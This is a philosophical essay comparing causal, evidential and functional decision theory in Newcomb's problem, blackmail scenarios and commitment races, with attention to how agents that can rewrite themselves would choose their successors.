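Suppose a CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's problem later in the day, with a Predictor whose accuracy is 0.9. Yudkowsky lets such an agent either keep its decision procedure or adopt one that differs only in that it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the Predictor has not yet examined the agent, the rewrite causally affects the forecast, so CDT counts the full difference between a one-boxer's expected $900,000 and a two-boxer's expected $101,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $799,000 for the change. For any accuracy R, the change is worth (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000,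 which is also the margin by which EDT prefers one-boxing to two-boxing.

Once the examination is over, the same change costs $1,000, because all it does is make the successor leave the visible money behind.

The larger figure assumes that the Predictor predicts rewritten agents as accurately as it predicts others. If its accuracy fell to 0.6 for agents that had just become one-boxers, they could expect $600,000, and the change would be worth $499,000.

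An agent may also be unsure whether the examination has happened yet. If q is the probability that it is still to come, an unconditional switch to one-boxing is worth q × $800,000 − $1,000, which is positive whenever q is above 1 in 800. Yudkowsky does not give this formula, but it follows from his set-up.

### Commitments that the agent would pay to undo

*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, part of the online reference work Arbital, describes a cruder way for an agent to control its later self. Before the Predictor arrives, a CDT agent pays $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Later, to its surprise, it gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100. It pays again because it wants the $1,000 and nothing can now change what is in the opaque box. It does so even if it believes that the Predictor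 foresaw the whole sequence and left the box empty. In that case it goes home with $800, $200 less than if it had never hired anyone.

Philosophers call a commitment that the agent cannot undo "binding", and Meacham (2010) distinguishes two meanings of the word in *Binding and Its Consequences*. In the first, the agent has extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome of a whole course of action. In the second, the agent has exceptional willpower and always carries out its plans. Only the extra options help an agent that always follows CDT, because using willpower to carry out a plan contrary to CDT would mean not following CDT.

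In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a bound agent as an automaton that executes a plan, without deciding anything, when the time comes to take the boxes. He can therefore accept, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent would bind itself in advance and end up with one box, while denying that anyone can rationally decide to take one box.

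A rewrite can produce a successor that still weighs its options rather than acting as an automaton, but does so by a procedure that ranks one-boxing highest. That successor would not pay to undo the change.

### The successor that a CDT agent would build

Yudkowsky shows only that the agent prefers the patched procedure to its own, and he allows that it might prefer a third to both. Writers on the subject call whatever procedure the agent would choose "Son of CDT", and Arbital gives the usual account.

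Suppose a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will face the boxes at 9 a.m. It reasons that its actions at 7 can affect what a Predictor learns from a scan at 8, but not what a Predictor learned from a scan at 6. It therefore designs a successor that one-boxes if the Predictor's information about it dates from after 7, and two-boxes if the information is older. The successor reasons roughly as an FDT agent would about any forecast or copy that arises after 7, and as a CDT agent would about anything earlier, so its design does not need to mention Newcomb's problem.

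The same cutoff determines how it acts in a prisoner's dilemma against a selfish clone. It cooperates if the clone was made after seven and defects if the clone was made before, even though the earlier clone also gains the power to rewrite itself and ends up with an identical procedure.

A shorter page, Arbital's *Son of CDT*, says that the moment of writing has "magical significance" for the successor, and that any agents the successor creates will inherit the same moment. If the successor writes a new version of itself at noon, that version will still use seven as its cutoff. An agent that first gains the power to rewrite itself at noon does worse, because its successor will use noon as the cutoff and two-box against every Predictor that examined the agent during the morning.

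### Whether CDT gives a reason for the exception

The clause about early examinations seems perverse, and some people in online discussions have denied that a CDT agent would write it. They point out that at seven o'clock the agent is choosing a procedure and has not yet reached the boxes. A Predictor that scanned the agent at six and can foresee the rewrite will have filled the box if the agent was about to adopt a plain one-boxing rule. Such agents get the million, so including the exception seems to forfeit it.

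The usual answer is that this argument treats the choice at seven as if it could influence a forecast made at six, which CDT does not allow. An agent that reasoned this way would have been a one-boxer from the start and would not need a rewrite. A CDT agent calculates that the exception earns an extra $1,000 whenever it applies and does not affect the contents of the box.

Another argument for the simple rule starts from an agent that wants to maximize something, such as paperclips. It should create whichever successor will gather the most resources, and a successor that one-boxes against every competent Predictor will gather more than one that makes exceptions. But a CDT agent accepts this comparison only if creating the successor causes the Predictor to make a second examination. Otherwise, the extra resources go to agents whose boxes the Predictor has already filled, and the CDT agent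 does not think that writing different code can make it one of them.

I think the defenders of the exception are right about what CDT implies when the agent can write any code it likes, but their conclusion depends on that condition. Textbook CDT has no account of self-modification, so someone has to add one and say whether the old agent reviews every decision its successor will make or picks from a few ready-made procedures. If the only available alternative to CDT is a plain one-boxing rule, the agent will adopt it whenever q is above one in 800.

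The exception is also worth little, at most $1,000 in each encounter, and the successor can use it only if it knows when the Predictor examined it. If it can't tell, the CDT agent designing it would want it to take one box unless the chance of a late examination was below one in 800, by the same calculation as before. If agents seldom know how old a Predictor's data is, Son of CDT would nearly always take one box.

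### Three Predictors and a late change

A Predictor that scans the program at six can forecast in two ways. It can work out what that program would choose, ignoring the possibility of a rewrite, or it can work out both the rewrite and what the successor will choose. A Predictor that waits until eight can read the successor directly.

The payoffs below hold if each Predictor makes no mistakes in what it attempts, the original agent follows CDT, and the successor knows which Predictor it faces.

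| Procedure in place at nine | Scan at six, rewrite ignored | Scan at six, rewrite foreseen | Scan at eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, with no rewrite | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Plain one-boxing rule | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Son of CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| FDT | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself to follow FDT. If the Predictor ignored the rewrite, the agent takes both boxes, because the forecast was based on the old CDT procedure and would have been the same whatever the new procedure chose. If the Predictor foresaw the rewrite, it must have modelled the new procedure, so the agent takes one box and gets the million.

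Son of CDT and FDT therefore act differently only when the Predictor scanned the old agent and foresaw the new one. In that case, the exception leaves the successor $999,000 poorer than an FDT agent. The CDT agent that wrote the exception expected the box to be empty, and believed that a successor that simply one-boxed would have gotten nothing. A CDT agent that is free to write any code never gets the million from this Predictor. An EDT agent rewriting itself at seven would leave the exception out, because doing so would be evidence that the Predictor had filled the box at six.

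Now suppose the agent makes the opposite change, showing the Predictor a one-boxing procedure and switching to two-boxing after the examination. A Predictor that ignores later changes fills the box, and the agent leaves with $1,001,000. A Predictor that foresees the switch leaves the box empty, and so does one that waits until the agent has finished rewriting itself. But if the agent can rewrite itself again after the scan at eight, the Predictor that waited is as vulnerable as one that scanned at six, unless it can foresee every remaining change.

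The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001), writing about people disposed to fulfil their threats and ignore the threats of others, remarks that it would be best merely to appear to have these dispositions. In Newcomb's problem, though, pretending to be a one-boxer gains at most $1,000 more than being one, and it risks the million. If f is the chance that the Predictor foresees the switch to two-boxing, pretending is worth $1,001,000 − f × $1,000,000 on average, which beats a guaranteed $1,000,000 only if f is below 0.001. A CDT agent planning before the examination should therefore irreversibly become a genuine one-boxer, unless it is at least 99.9 percent sure that the Predictor would miss a later change.

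### Acting on the commitment one would have made

Many agents cannot rewrite themselves, and others would have to use resources to do it. The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose argument Yudkowsky takes up, observed that an agent that keeps spending resources to restrain its later self will do worse than one that sticks to its plans without doing so. This suggests that an agent could instead ask which commitment it would have made if it could, and act accordingly.

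Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, call the causal version of this idea policy-CDT. They consider it as a repair for CDT in a two-stage deal that lets a seller profit from predicting the buyer. A policy-CDT agent follows the policy that was best by CDT's standards at some earlier time, whether or not it could have committed to it then.

Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* defends a closely related theory on the ground that it does what people want from a notion of rationality better than CDT does. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar idea called "generalized precommitment", a single commitment made now to cover a class of future situations. Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher who defends one-boxing on causal grounds, thinks people should commit themselves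 in this way even if they don't know whether they will ever meet a Predictor.

It is hard to say which earlier point counts. Oesterheld and Conitzer first try a moment just before the earliest decision in the scenario. They test this with a story that begins on Thursday, when the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a Predictor scans the agent's brain, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem, with a prediction based only on Friday's scan. The agent could not have committed itself on Thursday, and it may have thought the later events very unlikely. But a commitment to one-boxing made on Thursday would have caused the Predictor to fill the box, so policy-CDT recommends one-boxing on Saturday.

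If the peppermint choice is removed, the agent's earliest decision is the one on Saturday, after the scan, so policy-CDT recommends taking both boxes. The choice about the peppermint doesn't affect the boxes, the scan or what the agent knows about the Predictor, yet removing it changes the advice on a choice worth up to a million dollars. In McClennen's terms, policy-CDT violates separability, the principle that what an agent should do now must not depend on which decisions it faced earlier.

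The peppermint example seems to me a serious objection to this version of policy-CDT, though it might not make much practical difference. Any adult has made thousands of trivial decisions before meeting a Predictor. If policy-CDT counts from the first of them, it would recommend one-boxing against almost any Predictor that examined the person after early childhood. The problem is that its reason for doing so depends on a starting date, which in the peppermint story is set by where the storyteller begins. Son of CDT also treats one moment as special, but that is the moment when the agent gains the power to change itself.

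Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory fixes the point of view once and for all. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The theory scores each strategy by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

Here ic(wᵢ : CS) is the initial probability of a possible world wᵢ on the supposition that the agent follows the strategy, and iu(wᵢ) is the value the agent initially gave that world. The agent performs the act that the best strategy prescribes in its present situation. It still uses what it has learned, since the strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of knowledge. The theory has an evidential and a causal version, which differ in how they interpret the supposition.

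A peppermint can't affect this calculation, because the evaluation always starts from the agent's initial state. But the Predictor might have made its forecast before the agent was born, a case Meacham describes for another purpose. No strategy the agent adopts can cause that forecast, so the causal version should recommend two boxes. Its advice still depends on a special date, which is now the beginning of the agent's life. Meacham finds it arbitrary to rely on the first beliefs an agent happened to have, and he prefers the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence. That settles what the agent is supposed to know, but a causal calculation still needs a date to settle which events count as effects of the strategy. FDT and the evidential version don't need one.

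### Whether a theory should recommend its own replacement

Yudkowsky counts the CDT agent's wish to rewrite itself against CDT. He calls a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it would prefer to have a different one. The term applies even if the agent cannot change, as with a human two-boxer who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets not being a one-boxer. Arbital repeats a programmer's complaint that no sufficiently advanced AI would keep using such a theory for longer than 500 milliseconds.

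Yudkowsky concedes that the wish alone proves nothing, and his example shows why. A superintelligence offers a parent a choice between box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000, and will kill her daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. It reads her thoughts, so she can't save the child by calculating that A is the better choice. She has to become someone who picks A because it comes first in the alphabet. Any sensible agent would make that change if it could, but nobody would conclude from this that choosing alphabetically is rational.

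He therefore limits the charge to fair problems, in which everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff, whatever procedure led to it. An agent has a real defect if it does systematically worse than others in such a problem and can foresee this. In his view, Newcomb's problem is fair because the Predictor does not care why anyone takes one box.

Defenders of CDT, among them the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, reply that the Predictor rewards irrationality. James Joyce develops this reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Arbital quotes. In his example, Rachel has taken the $1,000 and Irene has refused it. Irene asks Rachel if she wishes she were like Irene, and Rachel can happily say yes. She wishes she had been the type of person for whom the psychologist making the prediction put $1,000,000 in the account. She is wishing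 for Irene's options, which doesn't commit her to approving of Irene's choice.

Pruss (2010) makes the same distinction with two conditionals about a two-boxer called Tamara. She would have got a lot more money if she had been disposed to one-box, but slightly less if she had one-boxed on this occasion. Whether she should have the disposition is therefore a separate question from whether she should perform the act, and a rewrite before the examination addresses only the disposition.

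In Parfit's summary, the philosopher David Gauthier held that if we acquire a disposition because we reasonably believe it will make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it. Parfit disagrees, arguing that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He also objects that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. This happens in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent has reason to become a one-boxer before the examination and a two-boxer after it. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes up this disagreement because many readers there assume something like Gauthier's view. It quotes Yudkowsky's principle that a rational agent should never end up envying another's "mere choices".

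In 1997 the philosopher Eric Barnes took a middle position, concluding that two-boxing is the rational act but that rational agents will usually take one box, because they will have rationally adopted the disposition to do so. This position is consistent, and it describes the CDT agent that rewrites itself before it is examined. It doesn't help an agent that learns of the problem only after the examination.

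Arbital objects to the word "type" in Rachel's defence. Rachel says that she can do nothing now to alter her type, but her type is the output of the procedure she is running at that moment. If she controls her act, she controls her type in much the same sense. A causal theorist will answer that only the act has effects still to come. Each side relies on its own account of what it means to imagine choosing differently, so this exchange is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

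Yudkowsky gets further with an argument about timing. When someone pays to restrain a later self, Yudkowsky asks whether people who decide early fare better than people who make the same decision late. If they don't, the payment is wasted, and an agent that feels it must pay is flawed. He argues that in Newcomb's problem, people who resolve in advance to take one box do no better than people who decide to do so on the spot. A causal theorist objects that only the first group caused its good fortune.

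The two groups fare equally well if the Predictor foresees every change. If it scans at six and ignores later rewrites, an agent that becomes a one-boxer at five gets $1,000,000 and one that does so at seven gets nothing. Yudkowsky's description rules out this case, because his Predictor can extrapolate the decisions of any agent, committed or not. His argument therefore counts against CDT only if the Predictor has that kind of foresight.

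Oesterheld and Conitzer, who reject CDT for other reasons, do not find its change of advice in Newcomb's problem especially damaging. The agent loses causal control of the box's contents at a definite point, the examination, so a causal theorist has a principled reason to value a commitment made before the examination but not one made after. They add that EDT's advice reverses in a comparable way when an agent loses evidential control.

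Yudkowsky himself gives an example of such a reversal. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random, and then choose an ice cream. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate and earns the drinker $1,000,000 after the trial. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns nothing. Eating vanilla ice cream pays an extra $1,000. In past trials, 90 percent of the people who ate each flavor had drunk the soda that creates a desire for it.

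After drinking, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. Before drinking, committing to a flavour gives the agent no evidence about which soda it will get, so it values a commitment to vanilla at $501,000 and one to chocolate at $500,000. It would therefore pay up to $1,000 in advance to stop itself from eating chocolate. If it is a defect for an agent to want a different decision procedure in a fair problem, EDT agents have that defect too.

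CDT and EDT can recommend their own replacement even when there is no Predictor. Meacham uses an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, at ever shorter intervals, so that after two minutes he has offered her infinitely many pieces. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many she loses Eden, which is worth 10 units. No single piece determines whether she accepts infinitely many, so both theories recommend taking each one. She ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all. Before the offers began, she would have preferred a rule that stopped after a hundred pieces.

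Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that Eve's problem is her inability to bind herself, not her decision theory. Meacham objects that this only shows she would be fine in a different situation, while a theory should give good advice in the situation she is in. The excuse would be fair if no theory could do better without binding, but cohesive decision theory does. It would not defend CDT in any case, because a CDT agent that can bind itself still leaves with $1,000 if the Predictor made its forecast before the agent was born.

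Meacham also lists cases in which we should not expect a theory to recommend itself. An agent may know that it will forget something important, that its values will change, or that it will fail to follow the theory. For example, an alcoholic who expects to give in to temptation should stay away from the bar, even though going and not drinking would be best if she could manage it. A theory that does recommend itself isn't necessarily a good one. Arbital notes that "Alphabetical Decision Theory" would recommend itself, since it comes before both "Causal" and "Logical" in the alphabet.

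Schwarz denies that one-boxers do better even in the long run. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a Predictor again sets out a box with $1,000 and an opaque box, but fills the opaque box only for people it thinks would two-box in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, and the committed one-boxers get $1,000 while the two-boxers get $1,001,000. If the Predictor's accuracy is 0.9, being a one-boxer costs $800,000 on average in Newcomb's Revenge and gains $799,000 in the original. An agent equally likely to face either problem would do slightly better as a two-boxer.

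Whether Newcomb's Revenge is fair depends on the definition. It is unfair by the standard in Yudkowsky's paper, because people who make the same decision get different payoffs. It is fair by Arbital's broader account of fairness under FDT, which allows payoffs to depend on how an agent would behave in any situation. A defender of FDT who relies on this account therefore has to address which Predictors an agent is likely to meet. One reader of Schwarz's post argued that people reward trustworthy characters all the time, while anyone who punished them for being trustworthy would be a rare sort of demon. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so real Newcomb problems are less common than they seem when only money counts.

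Schwarz, in the earlier *On Functional Decision Theory*, agrees that an engineer who wants an agent to prosper over its lifetime should consider how others will treat an agent of that design. But he says the engineer can change what the agent cares about and leave its decision theory alone. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others, which would cooperate with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma for the twin's sake. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he accepts because he thinks such situations practically never arise.

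## A blackmailer who has read the agent's original code

The successor that a CDT agent builds still treats any Predictor whose information predates the successor as CDT would. In Newcomb's problem, the successor therefore misses a prize that the CDT agent never expected it to win. Soares and Fallenstein describe a Predictor who can make money from the same behavior by issuing threats.

In the first, simpler case, a wealthy artificial agent plays the stock market. An AI researcher, known for honesty and for predicting such systems perfectly from their source code, has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. The virus lies dormant for a day after its release, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

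A CDT agent that finds the virus in place prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that was sure to refuse would have lost nothing. In this version, a CDT agent can protect itself by making sure it would refuse before the researcher steals its code, and CDT recommends paying for the chance to make that change.

The second case, the retro-blackmail problem, takes this protection away. The events happen in this order:

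1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, gets a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher works out from the original code how the agent will use that chance and whether the resulting program would pay.
4. If confident of payment, the researcher releases the virus and demands $100 million.
5. The agent pays, or both sides lose $150 million.

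### Why a CDT agent declines the repair

At step 2, the agent could install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands. Although the researcher has not yet decided anything, the patch would not change the researcher's forecast, because the forecast is based on the old code and the patch does not affect that code or what it implies.

Let p be the agent's probability that the threat will come. By causal reasoning, p is the same with or without the patch. The agent expects to lose p × $100 million without the patch and p × $150 million with it, so the patch has an expected cost of p × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent might even pay to avoid the patch. If the agent is certain that the researcher's model of it would decline the patch, it would be willing to pay $49 million.

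Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that chooses a whole policy in advance. It refuses to pay in the simple case, but it too pays in the retro-blackmail problem, because adopting a policy can't change the original code that the blackmailer has already read. Son of CDT pays for the same reason.

A CDT agent would decline the patch even if it could rewrite itself long before the theft, because the researcher will still steal a copy of the original program, perhaps from an archive. The relevant date is when the original code was written, and the agent remains exposed for as long as a copy survives.

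The researcher can therefore predict the outcome from the old code alone. The program follows CDT, so it will decline the patch, and any successor it builds will pay once the virus is in place.

This argument assumes that the researcher never sees the agent's current code. If the agent could show the researcher that code before step 4, the patch would prevent the threat. A CDT agent that expected the threat would then value the patch at $100 million and make sure the researcher saw it. Someone who wants to blackmail CDT agents therefore has a reason not to look at their current code.

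### Treating the model as an instance of oneself

Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with the reasoning they would like a decision theory to capture. The researcher predicts the agent's response by working out what an instance of the agent, started from the original code, would do. That instance will also consider the patch and reach the same conclusion as the agent. If both install it, the researcher foresees a refusal and leaves the virus alone. The agent therefore installs the patch, because if both declined, it would face the demand for $100 million.

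The CDT agent can accept all these facts and even be certain that the instance will make the same choice it does. But it treats the instance's choice as already settled and considers each case separately. If the instance installs the patch, no threat will come and the agent's own choice makes no difference. If the instance declines, the threat will come and the agent will be better off able to pay. Declining the patch is therefore never worse and sometimes better, which is also the standard argument for taking both boxes.

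An FDT agent, which reasons in the way Soares and Fallenstein prefer, has little need for the patch because it would refuse the demand anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it would not want to switch to CDT, even temporarily, after receiving a blackmail letter, since an algorithm that made such exceptions would be a tempting target.

The programmer is in a better position than the program because the original code will cause the researcher's forecast. CDT itself therefore recommends that the programmer build an agent that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't rely on an intelligent system to correct its own decision theory later, because a CDT system would use CDT to evaluate the correction.

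### A letter that makes payment good news

Soares and Fallenstein also claim, in a single sentence, that EDT "suffers from similar instability under self-modification, for similar reasons". The retro-blackmail problem does not show this. At step 2, an EDT agent would install the patch, because it would regard doing so as evidence that the instance installs it too, and so that no threat will come. The agent is vulnerable to a different scheme, in which paying is evidence of good news.

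*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) gives the usual version, called XOR blackmail after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest Predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The Predictor sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse. In the letter, the Predictor explains all this and asks for the $1,000.

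| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner who would pay | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| Homeowner who would refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose the letter arrives and she follows EDT. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites. Being someone who pays affects only the circumstances in which the letter comes.

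The tickle defence does not help here. The agent's choice is informative because the letter is true, and self-knowledge does not change that. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an EDT agent pays even if it already knows that it will. The only way they find to avoid this is for the agent to assign paying a probability of zero, so that EDT cannot evaluate that option.

Before any letter arrives, the same agent would choose differently. Let t be the probability of termites. A homeowner who would pay expects to lose t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000, and one who would refuse expects to lose t × $1,000,000. Committing to refuse is no evidence of termites at this stage, so EDT values the commitment at (1 − t) × $1,000. (The calculation in *Cheating Death in Damascus* subtracts the $1,000 even when no letter comes, which makes the difference a full $1,000 but doesn't change the verdict.)

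An earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein has much larger stakes. A trading agent believes there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher sends a message asking for $100 million. An agent that would pay expects to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while one that would refuse expects to lose $0.6 million. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to $99.6 million beforehand for a patch that made it refuse. Once the message has arrived, installing the patch would be a sign of the scandal, and the agent would pay up to $50 million to avoid installing it.

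This adds detail to Soares and Fallenstein's claim about EDT and also limits it. An EDT agent is safe from both schemes if it adopts a general policy of refusing before it receives any threat or message. It may not do so in time, because the letter may be the first it hears of the matter. A CDT agent facing retro-blackmail can never protect itself this way, because the researcher reads the code the agent started with. The objection that self-modification can't repair the weakness is therefore stronger against CDT than against EDT.

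Trading agents that would refuse to pay lose far less on average than those that would pay. Out of 1,000 that would pay, about 996 get the message and lose $100 million each, while out of 1,000 that would refuse, about four get it and lose $150 million each, and the rest lose nothing. A defender of EDT can correctly point out that among agents who receive the message, those who pay do better, but this comparison leaves out the refusers who got no message.

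### Blackmailers who make mistakes or threaten everyone

So far the blackmailers have been perfect Predictors. Suppose instead that an agent that would pay receives the threat with probability a, and one that would refuse receives it with probability b. If the demand is d and the threatened damage is D, the first agent loses a × d on average and the second loses b × D. An FDT agent refuses if b / a is less than d / D.

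Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case in which a blackmailer holds information that would cost both sides $1,000,000 if it came out, and asks for $1,000. The blackmailer always threatens agents that would pay and threatens refusers by mistake with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs an average of $900, so the FDT agent refuses. It does so even when it has received the threat and knows that the forecast was wrong. The break-even point is an error rate of 0.1 percent. (Their paper says that the agent pays at 0.011 percent, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they probably meant 0.11.)

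In the retro-blackmail problem, the demand is two thirds of the damage, so refusing is the better policy unless refusers receive the threat more than two thirds as often as payers do. The larger the demand compared with the damage, the less accurate the blackmailer needs to be for refusal to be the better policy.

A blackmailer who ignores the agent's policy threatens agents that would pay as often as agents that would refuse. Faced with such a blackmailer, an FDT agent pays any demand smaller than the threatened damage, as a CDT or EDT agent does. It also pays if the blackmailer is a researcher who read its original CDT code but didn't foresee that it would rewrite itself, just as it takes both boxes when a Predictor has made the same mistake.

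Whether a blackmailer can profitably ignore the agent's policy depends on how much a failed threat costs the blackmailer. The researcher gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so even a risk-neutral researcher would need a probability of payment above 0.6. If the researcher can't tell agents apart and more than 60 percent of them would pay, threatening all of them is profitable, and those that refuse lose $150 million each. If a failed threat costs the researcher almost nothing, threatening all of them is profitable even when only a small share would pay.

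Refusing therefore protects an agent only if the blackmailer can recognise it as a refuser, or if enough other agents refuse. In this respect, a refuser is better off if the blackmailer has its original code.

### Schwarz's one-dollar demand

Schwarz thinks that FDT's advice about blackmail is insane. He imagines a person who will be ruined if an indiscretion becomes public and who can prevent this by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably, though not infallibly. The person will never face such a situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmail. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz replies that this person already faces it, and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

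One reader answered that the story is impossible, since the blackmailer would never have threatened someone who follows FDT. This objection holds only if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, and Schwarz had a fallible one in mind. Another reader objected that with a fallible blackmailer, FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough. Schwarz replied that some fallible blackmailers would still be reliable enough that FDT recommends refusing to pay the dollar.

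Both are right, but whether FDT refuses depends on the size of the demand and the blackmailer's accuracy. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT refuses to pay the dollar only if the blackmailer threatens payers more than a million times as often as refusers. No human blackmailer is that discerning, so in practice FDT would advise paying. But Schwarz can make the same objection with a larger demand. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an agent that has already been threatened accepts a loss of $1,000,000 to save $1,000, and the blackmailer's error rate is only a little below one in a thousand.

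A third reply, which a reader quoted to Schwarz, is that the person in the story may exist only in the blackmailer's forecast, and that refusing makes this likely. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The third reply is weak if the blackmailer reads the agent's code without running it.

Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who face the demand, those who pay lose a dollar and those who refuse are ruined. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes refusers who were never threatened. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to test a theory by its results across many decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose.

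XOR blackmail makes this test awkward for a defender of CDT. Among people who hold the letter, EDT agents lose $1,000 and CDT agents lose $1,000,000. Schwarz can say that a proper comparison must hold the termites fixed, since paying doesn't affect them. But that relies on CDT's rule for what to hold fixed, so the test is no longer neutral. Schwarz himself objects that the standard by which FDT wins is "tailored to FDT".

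He also objects that if the blackmailer never errs, FDT bases the value of refusing entirely on situations in which no threat comes and the agent has nothing to refuse. A defender of FDT can accept this, because the procedure's output affects whether the threat comes even if the agent never has to act on it. But FDT is then far from the ordinary idea of weighing the options in front of you.

Schwarz's remedy is again to change what a CDT agent cares about, here by making it vengeful, so that it would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than give in. In the retro-blackmail problem, the agent would have to value its pride at more than $50 million. A researcher who found that value in the original code would not blackmail the agent. But the programmer must make the agent vengeful from the start, because a CDT agent that isn't vengeful has no more reason to become so than to install the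 patch. Unlike an FDT agent, a vengeful agent also refuses a blackmailer who threatens everyone regardless of how they would respond, and loses $150 million when paying would have cost it $100 million.

### When the blackmailer commits first

The researcher in the retro-blackmail problem does not blackmail agents that would refuse to pay. Suppose the researcher can also make commitments, and commits to releasing the virus whether or not the agent is predicted to pay.

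| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher threatens only if expecting payment | Agent loses $100 million, researcher gains it | Neither loses anything |
| Researcher threatens regardless | Agent loses $100 million, researcher gains it | Each loses $150 million |

An agent that knows the researcher has made this commitment does better by paying. A researcher who has not yet committed and knows that the agent is committed to refusing does better by making no threat. Each side therefore wants to commit first.

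The essay *The Commitment Races problem* describes this as a general danger for agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats. The order that matters depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time, because an agent that already knows of a commitment will adapt to it. This gives agents a reason to commit early, when they know little and are more likely to commit to something foolish.

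If the researcher reads the agent's code before deciding whether to commit, the agent's policy still influences that decision, because a program that would refuse even a committed blackmailer gives the researcher no reason to commit. If the researcher committed without considering how the agent would respond, refusing does not prevent the blackmail, and an FDT agent should pay. The agent may not know which of these happened. If each side's policy depends on a model of the other's, there may also be no fact about who went first. Two programs that each ran the other before choosing would never finish.

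If both sides commit without knowing about the other, both lose $150 million. The essay gives an example in which two artificial agents, each wanting only to defend itself, rewrite themselves early on to punish bullies. They use different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain, so when they meet years later, each counts the other's demands as bullying, and they end up at war. Another essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), describes the same kind of mutual destruction but questions whether agents would be under so much pressure to commit quickly.

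That doubt is reasonable when the blackmailer forecasts carefully from the agent's code. An FDT agent can then take its time, because the forecast will match its eventual decision. The agent has reason to hurry only if the blackmailer might commit before working out what the agent would do.

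## A predictor that simulates the agent itself

The blackmailers in the retro-blackmail problem use an agent's code to work out what it would do. A Predictor can also run that code, or a detailed enough model of a person's mind, and see what it does. This matters for CDT because an agent that knows it is being predicted this way has reason to wonder whether it is the simulation.

Neal describes a Predictor that measures a human participant's brain and body in great detail while she waits in the examination room. It then simulates her deliberation on a computer fast enough to finish before she reaches the boxes, and it fills the opaque box if the simulated participant takes only that one. If the computer is too slow, the Predictor could in principle slow the participant down by sending her through a strong gravitational field on the way to the boxes.

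### Whether near-perfect prediction needs a simulation

A Predictor that sorts people into categories becomes more accurate as it uses more traits, but only up to a point. Once its data include the strengths of individual connections in the brain, no two people are alike, so records of how earlier people chose help little. The Predictor then has to use knowledge of how brains work to calculate what this particular brain will do, which is why Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy requires a simulation.

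The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the same view independently. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), he imagines a participant who tries to outwit the Predictor. The participant remembers a counsellor he disliked at summer camp, counts the letters in the words that come to mind, gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. Any memory could determine the choice in this way, so Aaronson calls the prediction task "you-complete", meaning that whoever can do it reliably can predict everything else about you.

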